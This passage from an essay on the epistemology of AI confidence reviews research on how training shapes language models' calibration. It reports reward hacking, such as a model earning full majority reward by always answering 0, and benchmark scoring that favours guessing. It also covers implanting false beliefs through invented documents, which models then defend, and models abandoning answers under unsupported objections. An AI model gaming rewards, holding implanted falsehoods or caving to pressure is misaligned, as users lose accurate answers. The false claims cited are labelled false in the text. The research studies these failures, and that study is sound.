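Leng and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They report that ordinary preference training worsened calibration, but their figures are more mixed. They tested the Llama model on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning, and its calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

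Calibration usually got worse when the training itself asked for confidence scores. In this version, the researchers added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the biased reward model could reward high scores directly. Calibration error was higher than before preference training in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On school mathematics problems without written working, this model got 10.5% of the answers right and had a calibration error of 89.5 points. These figures add up to 100, so the model must have claimed complete certainty almost every time.

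Leng and colleagues also tried correcting the reward by raising it for confidence in answers that scored above average and lowering it for confidence in those that scored below. On a set of common-sense questions answered without written reasoning, the calibration error was 5 points, compared with 17 after ordinary preference training. AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the model's confidence was closer to its average accuracy but hardly any more useful for spotting its mistakes. These models date from 2024, and the results explain how approval can inflate confidence but don't measure how much it does so in current models.

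### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. It compares models to students taking an exam. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it should score about 70. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60 but makes about 30 fewer false statements.

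According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), eight widely cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. A developer who wants a high score on them therefore has a reason to prefer a model that always answers.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored rather than add new tests for made-up answers. If a model lost 3 points for a wrong answer and gained 1 for a right one, guessing would raise its expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. In the example, the 40 guesses would then lose about 80 points.

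This incentive affects what a model writes more than its underlying confidence, so it encourages the unhedged answers that worry DeVilling. Changing the marking scheme would help only if the model can distinguish its reliable answers from its guesses.

### Rewarding certainty and agreement

Checking answers takes a lot of work, and many questions have no answer key, so researchers have tried using the model's own confidence as the reward. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao and colleagues sample several responses to each question and train the model to favor those in which it was most certain of its words. They chose this reward because models are often less confident on unfamiliar tasks. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues reward low entropy, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few possible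 next words. They report better results on five sets of mathematics and science questions, with models from three families.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues reward agreement instead. The model answers each question several times, and training strengthens the responses that match its most common answer. The researchers expect this to help as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single answer.

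This resembles bootstrapping, except that a model often gives different answers to the same question, whereas Roxanne's gauge could never disagree with itself. If a model divides correctly most of the time, the majority answer will usually be right and the training will make mistakes rarer. But if it usually follows a bad rule, the majority answer will usually be wrong, and the training will remove the correct answers it sometimes gave. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof along these lines. For a single question, majority reward drives the model towards always giving its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

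Agreement is also easy to achieve without solving anything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes the small model Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-reward training on science questions. One question was about preparing a sugar solution and another was about the top speed of a wheel. The model worked out the right answers, 68.4 grams and a short formula, but then gave 0 as its final answer to both. Every sample ended in 0, so every sample earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports that three Qwen models got sharply worse during majority-reward training on mathematics.

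### Why scattered errors do less harm

Even so, majority reward often works nearly as well as marking against the true answers, which is puzzling if it only strengthens what a model already tends to say. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the adjustments from hundreds of questions into a single change to the model. At the usual batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong majority on one question therefore does little harm by itself. The harm depends on whether the errors on different questions push the model in the same direction.

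In the first batch they examined, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The combined change still made right answers more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

Wilson and colleagues also reversed some of the true marks and compared the resulting change in the model with the change the true marks produce. Their measure is 1 when the two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they are opposed. It stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20% of the marks at random. It fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by marking the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right. When they reversed about 30% this way, it was −0.13, so the training was pushing the model away from right answers.

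The last-digit rule makes the second kind of error. All 17 of its false "prime" verdicts up to 100 come from the same step, so training on 21, 51 and 91 would push a model that relied on the rule in the same direction. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues expect majority reward to fail on widely shared misconceptions. They also found that rewarding certainty gives a slightly worse direction than rewarding agreement, because it favours confident responses to every question. The measure was 0.90 for Zhao and colleagues' method on one small Qwen model, and between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models when corrected for response length. On two Llama models it was below 0.8 even with the correction.

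When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both ways, training on true answers worked better than majority reward. The most common of 64 answers to each problem in a mathematics test was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after majority reward and 84.5% after training on true answers. The gap was much smaller for single answers, where accuracy rose by about 24 points with majority reward and 26 with true answers. Majority reward had mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it already gave most often. But among the hardest problems in the test, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of these had a right one after majority-reward training on other problems.

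The training runs were short, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. Good results on these models are therefore weak evidence that their confidence was a sound guide.

### Rewarding right answers

Marking against an answer key avoids the problem of confident error, but only on questions where good and bad methods give different answers. The last-digit rule and trial division differ on just 19 of the numbers from 1 to 100. If a model sometimes divides and sometimes looks at the last digit, it can learn to prefer division only from those 19 numbers.

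A model that never divides is worse off. A common form of this training compares several responses to the same question and strengthens the better ones. If every response gets the same mark, there are no better ones to strengthen. A model that always used the last-digit rule would get 91 wrong every time and 97 right every time, so it would learn nothing from either.

An ordinary right-or-wrong reward also ignores how sure the model was. A lucky guess earns as much as a proof, and an honest doubt earns nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that this training made models' calibration worse, and they proposed a reward that counts confidence as well. If q is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

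c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it can earn more only by becoming more accurate.

The last-digit learner's "prime" verdicts illustrate both effects. She would earn an average of 0.19 per verdict at 95% confidence and 0.33 at 57.5%. If she kept the rule but lowered her confidence for multiples of 3, as in the earlier table, she would earn 0.47. If she switched to trial division and was certain of its answers, she would earn 1.

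*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains why Damani and colleagues didn't use the logarithmic score, another standard measure that also favours honest figures but has no upper limit on its penalty. With that penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, even if the model honestly stated 50% confidence. The model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. Under the Brier penalty, an honest attempt never averages less than 0.

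Damani and colleagues report that their reward improved calibration without much loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions the training hadn't covered. It also did better than training a separate program to estimate confidence afterwards. But this kind of training can only reinforce confidence figures that a model sometimes writes, and the small models Wang and colleagues tested rarely wrote low ones.

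The similar-sounding "confidence-calibrated reward" proposed in *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) works differently. Right answers add to the model's reward and wrong answers subtract from it, in proportion to a measure of the model's confidence. If gains and losses have equal weight, a model that is right 57.5% of the time gets the highest average reward by being as confident as possible, while one that is right 45% of the time gets it by being as unsure as possible. The reward therefore discourages confidence in answers that are probably wrong, but it gives a model no incentive to be 57.5% confident when it has a 57.5% chance of being right.

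### What the four positions make of these rewards

Whether a kind of training is meta-reliable and whether it ties confidence to accuracy are separate matters.

| What the training rewards | Does it tend to produce reliable methods? | Does it tie stated confidence to accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Where people can recognise good answers | No, if confident wording earns more |
| Test scores with no credit for doubt | On questions like those in the test | No |
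| The model's own certainty | While its confident answers are mostly right | No |
| Its majority answer | While its errors are scattered | No |
| Checkable right answers | On the range of questions checked | No |
| Right answers and calibration | On the range of questions checked | Yes, on that range |

A reliabilist who follows Goldman judges an answer by the method that produced it and by the table's middle column. The last column matters only for hedged answers. The majority reward is the hardest to classify because the same procedure improves one model and ruins another, depending on the errors the model started with. Whether the procedure is meta-reliable therefore depends on how broadly we describe it, which is the generality problem again, applied to training instead of to answers.

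Foley would ask whether the confidence survives reflection, if a model can reflect at all. The model that answered 0 fails this test because its own working contradicts its answer. But if majority reward had entrenched the last-digit rule in a model whose reasoning no longer included multiplying, the confidence might survive any reflection the model was capable of. On Huemer's view, rewarding a model for writing "95%" doesn't affect justification unless it also changes how things seem to the model.

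Before anyone had tested reward models for a bias towards confident wording, developers could reasonably have overlooked it. That excuse is much weaker now, because the test needs only two copies of an answer with different confidence scores attached. Developers who use a model's own certainty as a reward can first try the method on questions with known answers, as Wilson and colleagues did, so they don't have to take it on trust where they have no answer key.

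### False facts from invented documents

Developers can also raise a model's confidence in a claim by training it on more text that treats the claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. For each one, a language model wrote tens of thousands of documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's internal numbers directly.

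Some claims were easy to believe, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors, and some were absurd, such as the idea that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The documents affected much more than direct answers about the claim. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the false figure when it wrote code for a smart oven. Claims stated in the prompt also spread to related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. To challenge the model, the researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Except for some of the absurd claims, the beliefs trained in through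 documents largely survived these challenges, and some models tried to persuade the second model that the claim was true.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false beliefs either. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and tried four ways of making it reason longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F.

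Slocum and colleagues also used probes to read the models' internal activity. A standard probe for truth mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The probes caught most of them but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. (A probe that succeeds doesn't prove disbelief, because it may be detecting something odd about the invented documents.)

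This training is not a meta-reliable way to acquire beliefs, because the same procedure would produce documents for any claim, just as Carl's teacher would have taught any rule. From the inside, though, the model's situation is closer to Radha's, since every apparent authority it read on the subject agreed. Another of the subtle claims is that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane. If the model were capable of belief, an internalist who thinks Radha has some justification should also think the model has some justification for believing this claim.

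Belief depth, as Slocum and colleagues use the term, is much the same as Foley's depth of confidence, so their experiment comes close to testing his standard. Trained beliefs in plausible falsehoods meet it. Belief in a false law of gravity does less well, because that law conflicts with so much else that the model has learned. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text.

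Vavova's principle gives another reason for concern. A model told that part of its training was false has some reason to lower its confidence in claims that might be affected, but the models hardly did so. They couldn't know which claim was meant, but a person told that one of their recent textbooks was fake would at least become more cautious about what they had just learned.

### Learned reactions that lower confidence

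Training can also change a model's confidence without mentioning it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on short replies to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version used 343 replies from a speaker who believes he is incapable, and another used 343 replies to the same events from a speaker who believes he is capable. Hardly any of the replies had anything to do with answering factual questions.

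The researchers then gave the models 817 multiple-choice questions and added "I don't know" as an option. On questions that both versions answered correctly without that option, the "incapable" version put 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability on "I don't know" as the other version did. In Qwen3-8B, the "incapable" version put 20.3% on it and the other put 3.6%. Without the option, the two versions got almost the same share of questions right.

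The training also raised doubt about as much on questions the model got right as it did overall. In Qwen3-8B, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" 16.7 points more often on questions that both versions got right, and 15.8 points more often across all questions. The other models had similar gaps. If the training had made the model better at recognising its limits, most of the increase should have come on questions it got wrong.

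The "incapable" versions also stated less confidence, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on a scale from 1 to 9. Here the gloomy tone mattered more than the particular belief, because training on replies from a speaker who felt worthless lowered confidence by about as much or more. Wu and colleagues compared opposite versions with each other, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from raising one version's confidence rather than lowering the other's.

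For a reliabilist, the two versions' answers are equally justified wherever they are equally accurate. Johnson King would give neither version credit, since neither did any extra checking. This kind of training isn't meta-reliable, because it responds to tone and would produce the same confidence or doubt however much the model knew.

### What standing firm shows

In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, models kept defending the false claims implanted in them, even when a challenger correctly disputed those claims. People often take this kind of firmness as a good sign, and it would have looked like knowledge if the claims had been true.

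Persistence is still some evidence of where a belief came from. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a method between the two that Slocum and colleagues compared. The method trains a model on invented documents so that it will accept whatever facts a user lists in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs gave way more easily in longer arguments than beliefs from documents about one fixed claim. So a model that gives way quickly may only have been following its prompt, while one that holds out has probably absorbed the claim in training, whether or not that training was sound.

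Training that has nothing to do with evidence can make a model willing to change its answer under pressure. Wu and colleagues measured how often models changed an answer after a user objected. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B did so more often after "incapable" training than after "capable" training, by 37, 11 and 47 points, although factual accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the choice of training made almost no difference. The objections included no evidence, so the study did not test how the models respond to evidence against their answers.

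A more useful test would count how often a model abandons wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones when challenged, and would separate objections that contain a reason from those that don't. A learner who has mastered trial division should keep her answer about 97 when someone frowns at it, but give up a mistaken answer about 91 when someone writes down 7 times 13. The thoroughly trained last-digit learner would keep both answers, even after seeing the factors of 91.
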